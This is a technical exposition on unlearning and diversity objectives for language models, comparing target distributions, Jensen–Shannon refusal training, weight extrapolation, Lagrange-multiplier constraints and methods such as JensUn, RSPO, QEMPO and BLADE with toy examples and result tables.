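Most of the methods so far reward a model for moving away from something without specifying where it should end up. Even H2DF, which trains each text's loss towards a target range, sets only how unlikely the old text should become, not what should replace it. A developer who knows what the model should do instead can choose a *target* distribution t and minimise D(π‖t). The divergence is still convex, but convex functions are easy to minimise, and this one reaches its minimum of zero only when π = t.

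With a task reward, the developer maximises E_π[r] − β·D(π‖t). This is the familiar penalised objective with t in place of the original model. The best policy π* scores at least as well as t, which has zero divergence from itself, so

E_π*[r] ≥ E_t[r] + β·D(π*‖t) ≥ E_t[r].

The best policy therefore always earns at least as much reward as the target, for any β and any text length. How useful this guarantee is depends on the target.

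### B as the target

In the four-response example, responses A, B, C and D have rewards of 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and D is gibberish. Rewarding reverse KL from the original model never made B the best choice.

Now let the target be "always B". Reverse KL from this target is infinite for every other policy, so we use forward KL, which is −log π(B). The objective becomes

E_π[r] + β·log π(B).

Any probability not given to B should go to A, which has the highest reward. If b is the probability of B, the score is 1 − 0.2b + β·log b, which is highest at b = 5β. The best policy answers B half the time at β = 0.1 and always when β ≥ 0.2. It never answers C or D, and lengthening the gibberish changes nothing, because q(D) does not appear in the objective.

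As in ordinary training, the gradient shrinks as the model learns the target. Once the target has a probability of 0.99, all other responses to that prompt share the remaining 0.01, including paraphrases of the original answer, which gradient ascent often makes more likely at first.

### Uniform predictions

If the developer only wants the model to know nothing about a text, a natural target is the uniform distribution u, which gives each of the K tokens in the vocabulary a probability of 1/K. Then

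KL(π‖u) = Σ π(j)·log(K·π(j)) = log K + Σ π(j)·log π(j) = log K − H(π).

Minimising this divergence is the same as maximising the entropy of the next-token prediction. Because entropy cannot be negative, the loss lies between 0 and log K, or about 10.4 nats for Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

In the earlier four-word "florist" example, training would settle when each word had a probability of 0.25. "Purple" would gain probability as well as "gardener", so probability would not concentrate on the runner-up. With 32,000 tokens, "florist" would end at about 1 in 32,000, and training would not push it any lower.

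At the optimum, the model still produces random tokens on the chosen prompts. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) accept this deliberately in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, because they want the model to behave on those prompts like a network with random weights, which cannot leak anything. They apply the loss to both question and answer tokens, and add ordinary training on retained data.

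The table shows their results for a Llama 2 7B chat model on TOFU, including those for two methods that train the model to refuse. Utility combines scores on retained questions, real authors and world facts. Forgetting is 1 minus the average of five measures of remaining knowledge.

| Method | Utility, forget 5% | Forgetting, 5% | Utility, forget 10% | Forgetting, 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
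| GradDiff | 0.000 | 0.877 | 0.559 | 0.935 |
| NPO with a retain term | 0.547 | 0.692 | 0.565 | 0.767 |
| Uniform target | 0.747 | 0.931 | 0.736 | 0.949 |
| Refusal target | 0.000 | 0.795 | 0.058 | 0.760 |
| Refusal target with answer preservation | 0.753 | 0.748 | 0.747 | 0.743 |

The forgetting score favours the uniform target, because random tokens hardly resemble any answer. The utility scores are better evidence that the damage is confined to what the model was meant to forget. In another test, Yuan and colleagues made Llama 3 8B forget 20 real people. With the uniform target, its accuracy on TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions fell only from 51.1% to 48.5%, whereas it fell to 7.4% with GradDiff and to zero with NPO. Its score on grade-school mathematics fell more with the uniform target, from 75.5% to 69.5%.

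### Refusals

Training a model to give a refusal such as "I don't know" produces more pleasant output than training it on random tokens, but the model can also start refusing questions it should still answer. In the 10% task, the refusal-trained model's answers to retained questions had a word overlap of only 0.14 with the correct answers. The model had not forgotten the correct answers, however. When Yuan and colleagues supplied the start of each one, it gave the next correct token an average probability of 0.83.

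The same measurement on the forgotten answers gave 0.74. This can happen because a refusal only has to be more likely than the answer at the first token. If "His" becomes very unlikely as a first word, so does the whole answer "His mother was a florist", even if the model would still complete "His mother was a" correctly. Anyone who can write the beginning of the model's reply could then recover the forgotten fact.

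Yuan and colleagues' *answer preservation* loss reduces the spread of refusals. For a retained question with correct answer y and refusal y′, it is

(1/β)·log[1 + (π(y′)/π(y))^β],

which cannot fall below zero. It pushes the refusal down and the correct answer up, and it pushes harder as the refusal becomes more likely. Overlap on retained questions rose from 0.14 to 0.71, but the forgotten answers' tokens still had an average probability of 0.70.

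### JensUn

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, train towards a refusal with Jensen–Shannon divergence. Their method, JensUn, repeats the string "No idea" until it matches the length of the answer to be forgotten. It then minimises

λ_F·E_forget[Σ JS(π‖refusal token)] + λ_R·E_retain[Σ JS(π‖original model)],

where the sums run over token positions and "refusal token" means a distribution that is certain of the next token of the refusal. Both terms lie between 0 and 0.693 per token.

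Forward KL to the same refusal would also have a lower bound of zero, but Singh and colleagues prefer Jensen–Shannon because of how it behaves at the start of training. If p is the probability of the refusal token, the gradient on its logit has size 1 − p under KL and ½·p(1 − p)·log((1 + p)/p) under Jensen–Shannon. When p is small, the first is close to 1 and the second is close to 0.

| Probability of the refusal token | Push, KL | Push, Jensen–Shannon |
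| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.000001 | 1.00 | 0.000007 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.023 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.108 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.137 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.034 |

At the start of training, the model still matches the original on retained data, so the retain term has zero gradient. With KL, the refusal term's gradient is nearly at full strength before the retain term can counteract it. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, this damaged the model early, and later training did not repair it. With Jensen–Shannon, the gradients of the two terms stayed similar in size.

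The initial gradient is small because the Jensen–Shannon divergence is flat there, which also makes it a weak reward for novelty. Under plain gradient descent on the logits with a step size of 1, a refusal token that starts with a probability of one in a million would need tens of thousands of steps to become likely. Singh and colleagues used AdamW, which enlarges small gradients. This probably explains why training gets started, but it also means that a small gradient does not guarantee a small first step. The balance between the two terms is therefore a more convincing explanation than the small initial gradient.

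The method was tested on 100 questions about five historical events, such as the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. A question counts as remembered if the model answers any of its many rephrasings correctly, with or without other solved questions in the prompt. The rephrasings matter because a refusal learned for one wording may not carry over to another. For one method, the share of questions counted as remembered was 43 percentage points higher under this strict test than with a single wording.

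The table gives results for Llama 3.2 3B. The relearning columns show how many forgotten questions the model could answer after further training on unrelated facts or on retained questions. The last column shows how often an automatic judge preferred the model's general answers to the original model's, with ties counting as half.

| Method | Remembered | After relearning, unrelated facts | After relearning, retained questions | Retained questions correct | Preferred by judge |
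| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 76% | – | – | 60.1% | 50% |
| GradDiff | 2% | 51% | 53% | 46.8% | 22% |
| RMU | 12% | 14% | 24% | 59.1% | 37% |
| KL to the refusal | 1% | 40% | 51% | 51.3% | 36% |
| JensUn | 0% | 3% | 23% | 56.0% | 48% |

Doubling JensUn's training to 400 steps cut the 23% to 3%. Models trained towards the same refusal with the KL method relearn far more, so a target alone does not make forgetting last. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the divergence, because the researchers tuned each method separately and JensUn's learning rate was about three times as high.

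Singh and colleagues also tried to recover the forgotten answers. They retrained the 400-step model on the answers for two of the five events and tested it on the other three. It answered 3 of 60 questions after 200 steps of retraining and 9 of 60 after 1,000. In a separate run, they added the first letters of the answer to the question, such as "Per" for the volcano Perboewatan, and recovered nothing. This is some evidence that the model doesn't share the weakness of refusals described above, though a hint in the question is a weaker attack than writing the start of the model's reply.

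Forgetting was less complete on larger tasks. When Phi-3 Mini had to forget ten famous people, it still answered 6.1% of direct questions about them and 16.3% of fill-in-the-blank questions. With twenty people and the same settings, the figures rose to 16.9% and 20.4%.

### Safe answers mixed into gradient ascent

Another approach keeps gradient ascent and adds examples of what to write instead. *Smoothed gradient ascent* (SGA), from *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), matches each text to be forgotten with several safe ones: similar answers that the model should retain, refusals, or harmless texts written by another language model.

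A smoothing rate r sets the weights. With K texts in total, one of them to be forgotten, the label weights are −(1 − (K − 1)r/K) for the forgotten text and −r/K for each safe one. A positive weight means that the model learns the text. The paper's equations disagree about the sign of r, but under these weights the model learns the safe texts only if r is negative. With four safe texts and r = −2, the loss to minimise is

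2.6·log π(forgotten) − 0.4·Σ log π(safe).

The four safe texts have a combined weight of 1.6, which is 1 less than the forgotten text's 2.6. This difference is the same for every negative r, so SGA amounts to GradDiff with a retain weight λ that is always below 1. In the earlier example with one shared direction, the two pushes never balanced when λ was below 1. The safe texts steer training, but the objective still has no minimum.

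The results fit this analysis. Pang and colleagues made OPT-2.7B, an older Meta model, forget a Harry Potter novel, then measured its *perplexity* (the exponential of the average loss per token) on Wikipedia text. Perplexity rose from 15.6 to about 10^71 with gradient ascent and to 670,000 with SGA at r = −2. Even the SGA figure is worse than the roughly 50,000 a model would score by guessing uniformly among OPT's tokens. Accuracy on nine standard tests recovered better. It was 47.6% originally, 36.7% after gradient ascent and 45.3% after SGA.

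Llama 2 7B fared better. Its perplexity was 9.0 originally, 47.3 after gradient ascent and 11.5 after SGA at the best setting for this measure. But on MUSE, a benchmark built from BBC news articles, SGA cut the same type of model's score for knowledge of retained articles from 55.2 to 1.9. Pang and colleagues count this as a pass because the benchmark only requires a score above zero.

The choice of safe texts also matters. On TOFU, texts written by GPT-4o-mini raised Llama 2's best forget-quality score from 0.007 to 0.266 but lowered Phi-1.5B's from 0.097 to 0.007.

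### Memorising first, then extrapolating

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, avoid gradient ascent by training the model to remember the text even better. They minimise the ordinary loss on the forget set plus the KL from the original model on retained data. Both terms have a floor at zero. They then move the original weights in the opposite direction:

θ_forget = θ_original + α·(θ_original − θ_memorised).

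If memorising raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.52, setting α = 4 lowers it to 0.42. The reasoning is that a network is roughly linear for small changes in its weights, so reversing the change in weights should roughly reverse the change in predictions.

Suppose memorising raises the probability of "florist" from 0.90 to 0.99, and the log-odds of the word change linearly. Extrapolating then gives "florist" a probability of 0.45 at α = 1, 0.07 at α = 2 and 0.0006 at α = 4. Training has a natural end, but a larger α always pushes the probability lower, so the extrapolation has no natural stopping point. Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the memorising stage converges without collapse, but their proof does not cover the extrapolated model.

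The table shows results for Llama 2 7B on MUSE. The privacy score measures how recognisable the articles are as training data, relative to a model that never saw them. A negative score means they are still more recognisable than in that model, and a positive score means they are less recognisable, which is also suspicious. The benchmark's acceptable range is −5 to 5.

| Model | Verbatim recall | Knowledge of forgotten articles | Knowledge of retained articles | Privacy score |
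| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Trained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0.0 |
| GradDiff | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 | 108.1 |
| Extrapolation, α = 2 | 18.2 | 19.8 | 55.2 | −32.0 |
| Extrapolation, α = 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 54.9 | −19.8 |
| Extrapolation, α = 8 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 49.5 | 35.8 |

At α = 4 the model forgot nearly everything it was meant to forget and kept its other knowledge, the best balance among the methods described here. On TOFU the advantage was small. Forget quality was 0.063 at α = 4 and 0.054 for DPO trained towards a refusal. A perfect match to a model that never saw the data would score 1.

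Huang and colleagues also describe a version with a chosen replacement answer. Extrapolation reverses whatever the model learned, so they *maximise* the loss on the replacement during the memorising stage. This brings back the unbounded term that the method was meant to avoid.

### When the target is wrong

If a developer chooses C, the poor response, as the target, the forward KL objective trains the policy towards C. At β = 0.2, the policy answers A 75% of the time and C 25%, and at β = 0.8 and above it always answers C. The optimum is well defined and training is stable, so the training curves would not reveal the mistake.

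In unlearning, the traditional target is a model trained without the forgotten data. Yuan and colleagues argue that this is a poor goal for language models, because such a model often invents answers. They trained one on TOFU without the forget set, and GPT-4o classed 74% of its answers to the forget-set questions as hallucinations. A reader could not tell whether a false statement about a real person came from unlearning or from an ordinary error, and the person might have to publish the true facts to correct it.

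Training a model to refuse avoids false statements, but the model may also refuse related questions it should answer. Singh and colleagues collected 4,000 answers from JensUn to questions on topics related to the forgotten ones. Overall, 4.2% were refusals or broken repetitions of a refusal, but the rate ranged from 0.5% for space missions to 9.0% for topics close to the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland.

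### Signs that something was removed

If a model replies to questions about one person with random tokens or "No idea" but answers fluently about similar people, its replies suggest that a developer removed something. This hardly matters when the removed material is instructions for making a weapon, but it may matter to a person who asked a company to delete their data.

Someone with access to the model's probabilities can look for subtler signs. The test with ten famous people used a membership score that rises as text becomes less likely. Before unlearning, the score was 218 for the texts to be forgotten and 205 for those to be retained. After JensUn, the scores were 1,398 and 315. Singh and colleagues consider such scores unreliable, partly because rescaling a model's outputs changes them, but here both groups of texts were scored with the same model, and their scores moved far apart.

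None of Huang and colleagues' settings on MUSE reached the accepted privacy range either. The score changes sign between α = 4 and α = 8, so some value in between would probably bring it into that range. But finding that value would require a model trained without the articles, which unlearning is supposed to make unnecessary.

### When nobody can name the target

A developer who wants a new game strategy, or a proof nobody has thought of, has no example to train the model towards. A uniform distribution over whole texts would be a poor target, because nearly all possible texts are gibberish.

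A milder option is to flatten the original model's distribution, but this raises the probability of the rarest outputs by the largest factor, whether or not they are any good. In the four-response example, taking the square root of each probability and rescaling raises B only from 30% to 33%, but the gibberish from 0.1% to 1.9%.

If the developer can recognise good outputs but not write them, the target can give equal probability to every response with a reward of at least 0.8. In this example, the model would produce A and B half the time each, which restores variety and excludes gibberish. But with whole texts, the developer can only find out which responses qualify by sampling them. If the model gives an excellent answer a probability of 10^−12, that answer will almost certainly not appear among a million samples, so it contributes nothing to training. To find it, the developer has to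 reward exploration again, and can decide in advance only how much reward or fluency the search may give up.

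## Constraints and Lagrange multipliers

With a bonus of weight β, a developer chooses an exchange rate between reward and divergence and accepts whatever policy results. With a constraint, the developer chooses an amount instead. This can take several forms:

- Maximise the reward among policies with a divergence of at least δ from the reference.
- Maximise the divergence, or the entropy, among policies with a reward of at least R.
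- Restrict which outputs the policy may produce at all, and maximise within that set.

### How a multiplier works

To enforce a divergence floor, the developer trains the policy on

E_π[r] + λ·(D(π‖q) − δ),

where λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, replaces the fixed weight β. After each training step, λ changes too:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(δ − D(π‖q))),

where η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the divergence is below δ and falls while it is above. Once λ reaches zero, only the task reward trains the policy, so pressure to diverge stops. This does not happen the moment the policy reaches δ. If λ is large by then, it keeps pushing until it has come back down, and the policy overshoots.

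If δ is above the measure's maximum, no policy satisfies the constraint. Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds 0.693, so with a floor of δ = 0.7 the multiplier rises at every step and the task reward matters less and less, until training is in effect maximising the divergence alone.

A floor can also be too easy to reach. In the four-response example, "always A" gives the reference's most common answer every time, but it satisfies any floor on forward KL because its divergence is infinite.

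### A floor of 1.2

Responses A, B, C and D have rewards of 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and surprisals of 0.51, 1.20, 2.31 and 6.91 under the reference. A developer who wants B might require a reverse KL of at least 1.2. Always answering A falls below this minimum, and always answering B just meets it. But a policy can also reach 1.2 by giving the ordinary answer A about 82% of the time and the gibberish D about 18%, and its reward of 0.818 is higher than B's 0.8.

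The result depends on what exactly has to reach 1.2.

| Requirement | Best policy | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse KL of at least 1.2 | 82% A, 18% D | 0.818 |
| Average surprisal of at least 1.2 | 89% A, 11% D | 0.892 |
| Surprisal of at least 1.2 for every output | Always B | 0.8 |

Average surprisal is the cross-entropy, which does not penalise randomness, so less gibberish is enough to meet a requirement on the average. Only the requirement on every output rules out A and selects B.

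Another problem with the KL floor is that the policies satisfying it do not form a convex set, so a mixture of two of them may violate it. "Always B" and the 82/18 policy both satisfy the floor, but an even mixture has a KL of only 0.51. As a result, there is a second local optimum almost exactly at "always B". If training settles there, the reward would have to fall before training could reach the better policy.

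Adjusting the multiplier also fails to produce the 82/18 policy. A fixed λ works like a fixed β, so the best policy is "always A" below 0.156 and "always D" above it. Suppose the developer finds the best policy after every update to λ. While the policy is "always A", λ rises slowly because the KL is 0.69 below the floor. When λ passes 0.156, the policy switches to "always D", whose KL is 5.7 above the floor, and λ drops sharply. Training keeps cycling between the two, with about eight rounds of "always A" for each round of "always D".

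Gradient training may instead get stuck. If the policy is close to "always A" and D's probability has fallen below about 0.0017, the gradient lowers D's probability further, however large λ becomes.

Average surprisal avoids the cycle in principle. It is linear in the probabilities, so the policies that satisfy the floor form a convex set. At λ = 0.156 every mixture of A and D scores the same, including the one the constraint requires.

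### Filtering whole trajectories

RSPO, the method of Zhou and colleagues, applies the requirement to every output, which here is a *trajectory*, the full sequence of states and actions in one episode. It trains policies one after another, and each new policy must differ from all the earlier ones. A trajectory's surprisal under an earlier policy is the sum of the surprisals of its actions under that policy.

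Zhou and colleagues begin with a floor on cross-entropy, which is average surprisal, then replace it with a filter on individual trajectories. A trajectory receives its task reward only if its surprisal is at least δ under every earlier policy; otherwise its reward is 0. In the four-response example with δ = 1.2, A's reward drops to 0 and B's stays at 0.8, so B has the highest reward. D also passes the filter, but its task reward is 0 and surprisal above δ adds nothing.

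The filter is sensitive to the threshold. At δ = 1.21, B fails too, and the best remaining response is C, with a reward of 0.2. The filter also works only if rewards are never negative. If the developer subtracted 1 from every reward, B would earn −0.2 and a rejected A would earn 0, so the policy would earn more by failing the filter. Zhou and colleagues assume non-negative rewards in their proof and note that adding a constant can ensure this when episodes have a fixed length. They also assume that there are several equally good policies that already differ by δ, so their proof does not cover cases where novelty reduces reward.

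Early in training, the filter may reject almost every trajectory and leave the policy with nothing to learn from. RSPO therefore gives rejected trajectories a different reward, w times their surprisal, which is the *reward switching* in its name. The filter rejects a trajectory only if its surprisal is below δ, so this bonus is less than wδ for each earlier policy. But if w were above about 1.57, a rejected A would receive more reward than an accepted B.

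Choosing δ is hard because two identical policies can have a nonzero cross-entropy. The four-response reference has a cross-entropy of 0.90 with itself, so a policy that never moved from the reference would satisfy an average floor of 0.9. RSPO sets each threshold to a multiple α of the cross-entropy between a fully random policy and the earlier policy. Zhou and colleagues used values of α from 0.3 to 1.1, depending on the task. They recommend adjusting α until the share of accepted trajectories drops at the start of training and then rises smoothly to 100%.

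### What the filter gained

In a navigation task with four goals, RSPO found a policy for each goal within four rounds, even without a bonus for rejected trajectories. In the hardest version, the smallest goal had the highest reward, and only RSPO learned to reach it. A variant that replaced the filter with an ordinary weighted bonus got as far as a policy for the second-largest goal.

The bonus for rejected trajectories mattered more in Monster-Hunt, a game in which two agents can safely eat apples or try to catch a monster together. An agent that meets the monster alone loses points. Without the bonus, the share of accepted trajectories stayed low throughout training. With only a bonus for unusual actions, RSPO missed the best strategy, in which both agents chase the monster. It found that strategy only with a second bonus for reaching situations where a network trained on the earlier policies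 predicted rewards badly.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a group of policies in parallel, using a cross-entropy bonus with a fixed weight. They tried seven weights between 0.001 and 1, and training converged only at 0.001. Cross-entropy adds up over an episode's actions, so a moderate weight can easily make the bonus outweigh the task reward, as happened with long gibberish. They tried no weight below 0.001, so the search does not show how wide the usable range is. Parallel training could also have caused some of the failures.

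The filter limits how similar a new policy may be to earlier ones, but not how much reward it may lose. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, average reward fell from 2,343 for the first policy to 1,194 for the fifth. On the hard StarCraft map, where RSPO found more distinct strategies than the other methods tested, the median policy still won 98.4% of its games.

### Two switches in one objective

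Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *DGPO*, constrain both sides. As in skill discovery, one network learns all the strategies at once, each under its own label, and a discriminator guesses the label from the states the agent visits. The diversity reward at each state is

log[p(own label) / (p(own label) + p(nearest rival label))],

where the nearest rival is the other label that the discriminator considers most likely. Comparing each strategy with its closest rival prevents two identical strategies from hiding in a set that is diverse on average.

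This reward is −0.693 when the discriminator gives both labels equal probability, and it approaches 0 as the probability of the correct label approaches 1. With two equally common strategies and an ideal discriminator, its average is the skewed KL with λ = ½, minus log 2, so it saturates like the other bounded measures. Chen and colleagues derive it as a lower bound on the KL between strategies. The bound is correct but uninformative, because it is never positive and KL is never negative.

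DGPO replaces the multiplier with two on/off switches. One depends on whether total diversity has reached δ, and the other on whether total task reward has reached a target R.

| Diversity reaches δ | Task reward reaches R | What trains the policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | Diversity |
| No | Yes | Diversity, counted twice |
| Yes | No | Task reward |
| Yes | Yes | Task reward and diversity |

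Since the diversity reward is never positive, a developer has to choose a negative δ. With δ = 0.1, the first switch would never turn on, and the policy would never train on the task.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that in theory one cannot pursue both constrained problems at once, and treat the combination as an approximation. In two versions of a task in which agents spread out over several targets, only DGPO and RSPO found all the solutions. DGPO converged more than 1.7 times as fast as RSPO in the easy version and more than 15 times as fast in the hard one, mainly because RSPO has to train a new policy for each solution.

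### Quality floors

A developer who cares most about quality can set a minimum reward and maximise variety subject to that constraint. The table shows the best policies for the four responses.

| Quantity to maximise | Average reward of at least 0.9 | Reward of at least 0.8 for every response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse KL from the reference | 90% A, 10% D | Always B |
| Entropy | 65% A, 30% B, 3% C, 1.4% D | 50% A, 50% B |

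When the constraint is a floor on average reward, a policy that maximises KL produces gibberish until its average reward falls to the floor. Maximising entropy works much better because entropy is concave and favours spreading probability over several responses, but the policy still produces gibberish 14 times as often as the reference.

Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, apply the entropy version to language models. They show that the best policy is

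π(y) = exp(λ·r(y)) / Z,

where λ is the multiplier on the quality floor. This is the familiar penalised solution with a uniform reference, and for whole texts a uniform reference is dangerous.

By the earlier estimate, there are 10^500 possible texts of 100 tokens, of which at most 10^87 are as likely as ordinary prose. If good texts score 1 and gibberish scores 0, λ has to be about 950 before the good texts have half the probability. With a true quality floor, the multiplier would rise that far. But Pan and colleagues set it by hand, to 250 in their main experiments, and R appears nowhere in their training loss. At 250, the exact optimum in this example is almost entirely gibberish.

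This may explain why entropy rose too far and reward fell sharply when they trained Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics problems with freshly sampled answers. They fixed it by applying the entropy-raising term only when the model's answers to a question were correct, which restores a quality requirement on individual outputs. The model then solved about as many problems on the first attempt as a model trained with a KL penalty, and more when allowed many attempts, especially on harder problems.

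They also trained on a fixed set of preference pairs, where the method, QEMPO, amounts to DPO without the reference model. The table gives the average of three diversity scores, and a quality score from GPT-4o, both on the MT-Bench questions. "KL penalty" means the usual penalised objective.

| Model | Diversity, original | Diversity, KL penalty | Diversity, QEMPO | Quality, original | Quality, KL penalty | Quality, QEMPO |
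| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.3 | 40.4 | 42.9 | 6.00 | 6.30 | 6.54 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 41.3 | 41.8 | 43.8 | 5.32 | 5.68 | 5.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.3 | 37.0 | 38.7 | 7.78 | 7.90 | 7.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5 | 38.0 | 39.2 | 7.67 | 7.80 | 7.84 |

QEMPO produced more diverse outputs than KL-penalised training on all four models. The quality gains on the two larger models are within the variation between runs. None of these models started producing gibberish, probably because training started from a good model and made only one pass over the data with a small step size.

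A second version, QEMPO-KL, adds a limit on KL divergence from the original model. Its solution raises the original probabilities to a power below 1, about 0.71 in the main experiments, before tilting them by reward. This keeps most of the original model's preference for sensible text, but it did not reliably protect quality. On Llama 3.1 8B, the score fell to 7.31, below the original model's.

### Excluding implausible outputs

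If the developer has no reward function that recognises gibberish, the original model's probabilities can serve as a rough substitute. *Contrastive decoding*, which Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this while a model is writing. It compares a large "expert" model with a small "amateur" and prefers tokens with a high value of

log p_expert − log p_amateur.

The difference in log-probability favours what the expert has learned and the amateur has not, but like any reward for a probability ratio, it can be large even when both probabilities are tiny. Suppose the expert gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.0001, and the amateur gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 10^−9. The differences are 0, 1.1 and 11.5, so the third token scores highest even though the expert gives it almost no probability.

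The method therefore allows only tokens whose probability under the expert is at least a fraction α, commonly a tenth, of the most likely token's. Here the cutoff is 0.05, which removes the third token and leaves the second with the highest score. The cutoff adapts to context. If the expert gives one token a probability of 0.98, no other token can pass. Sean O'Brien and Mike Lewis applied the method to reasoning problems in 2023 and kept the cutoff. The filter that protects only moderately rare tokens in reinforcement learning works the same way.

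A threshold of a tenth of A's probability removes D and keeps the other three responses. A reverse KL bonus with a fixed weight β then selects B when β is between about 0.29 and 0.54, although B did not win at any β while D was allowed. Above 0.54 the bonus selects C, so the threshold limits the damage from a weight that is too large but does not determine what the weight should be.

The threshold also removes good outputs that are rare. The unusual but sensible response E from the earlier example had the same probability as D, so no probability threshold can separate them. A threshold on tokens is less restrictive than one on whole texts, because a very unlikely text can consist of tokens that are each fairly plausible.

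### A multiplier for unlearning

*BLADE* combines a learned multiplier with a limit on how much each token has to change. It maximises the entropy of the model's predictions on the forget set, while a constraint keeps the loss on retained text below a budget ε. The forgetting loss for a token is

max(0, 0.7·log V − H),

where V is the size of the vocabulary and H is the entropy of the prediction. For Llama 2's 32,000 tokens, this reaches zero once the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing uniformly among about 1,400 of them. The gradient is then exactly zero, whereas a plain entropy target keeps pushing until the prediction is uniform.

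Let v be the loss on retained text minus ε, so that v is positive when the model is over budget. The full objective to minimise is

forgetting loss + λ·v + (ρ/2)·max(0, v)².

This is an *augmented Lagrangian*, whose squared term penalises going over budget immediately, before λ has had time to rise. The update is designed to raise λ faster than it lowers it. With the paper's settings, going over budget by 0.5 raises λ by 0.05, while staying under budget by 0.5 lowers it by only 0.005. *BLADE* calls this a permanent ratchet, but λ does slowly decay. The method also takes three steps of ordinary training on retained text before each forgetting step, and it changes only LoRA adapters.

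The ablations on a Harry Potter corpus, run with one random seed, show how these parts interact. The overall score is the harmonic mean of two measures of forgetting and one of retained knowledge.

| Version | Verbatim recall of forgotten text | Retained knowledge | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 0.000 | 0.658 | 0.823 |
| No repair steps | 0.000 | 0.631 | 0.819 |
| Entropy without the limit | 0.003 | 0.604 | 0.780 |
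| No multiplier or squared penalty | 0.002 | 0.092 | 0.233 |
| Gradient ascent as the forgetting loss | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.160 |
| NPO as the forgetting loss | 0.997 | 0.662 | 0.009 |

Gradient ascent destroyed the model even with the constraint in place. The constraint, like a retain term, leaves the forgetting loss without a minimum, and each step can do more damage than the multiplier can correct in time. With NPO, the model forgot too little and could still recite almost all of the text.

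On TOFU with a 1-billion-parameter model, *BLADE* scored between 0.800 and 0.808 overall, against 0.690 to 0.797 for PDU, an earlier method whose multiplier rises and falls at the same rate. PDU scored higher on BBC news articles, 0.577 to 0.544, but when the amount of news to forget grew fourfold, its score fell to 0.005 while *BLADE*'s stayed above 0.52.

### Fixed weights or learned multipliers

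For an ordinary KL penalty, choosing between a penalty and a constraint makes no difference to the optimum. Pan and colleagues show that the policy closest to the reference among those with a reward of at least R has the same form as the penalised solution, with λ = 1/β. A learned multiplier only finds the β that corresponds to a given R. This is still useful because R is easier to interpret than β and the right weight can change during training.

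A learned multiplier still requires choosing other settings. *BLADE*'s sensitivity tests varied five settings over eight values each, and the overall score usually changed by no more than 0.07. But a squared-penalty strength ρ of 0.5 made the model collapse on the Harry Potter task. The budget also needed adjusting, and was set to 0.85 times the initial loss on retained text for TOFU and 3.2 times for the other benchmarks.

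Oscillation is the other main drawback. PDU's loss on retained text repeatedly rose and fell during training, while *BLADE*'s usually spiked once and then settled. The slow decay of the multiplier probably helps, but the two methods also differ in their forgetting losses and in which weights they train. The ablation without a multiplier doesn't isolate its effect either, because it also removed the retained-text term from the forgetting step. Fixing λ at 1 would have been a fairer test.

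How a developer measures success can matter more than how the multiplier works. When the task was to forget 10% of TOFU, *BLADE* scored 0.803 overall, while a model that had never seen that data scored 0.677. The overall score rewards suppressing answers more than a model with no knowledge of the data would, and *BLADE* sometimes answers questions about forgotten material with gibberish. The suppression is also shallow. After one pass of retraining on the forgotten data, *BLADE*'s overall score on TOFU fell by 69% on average, and PDU's by 61%.

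The budget for retained text also limits an average, so it can allow severe damage to a small share of the texts, just as an average reward can hide gibberish. If the initial loss is 0.5 per token, a budget of 3.2 times that is 1.6. A model could stay within it even if its loss on a tenth of the retained texts rose to 11.5, about the same as guessing uniformly among 100,000 tokens, provided its loss on the rest stayed at 0.5.
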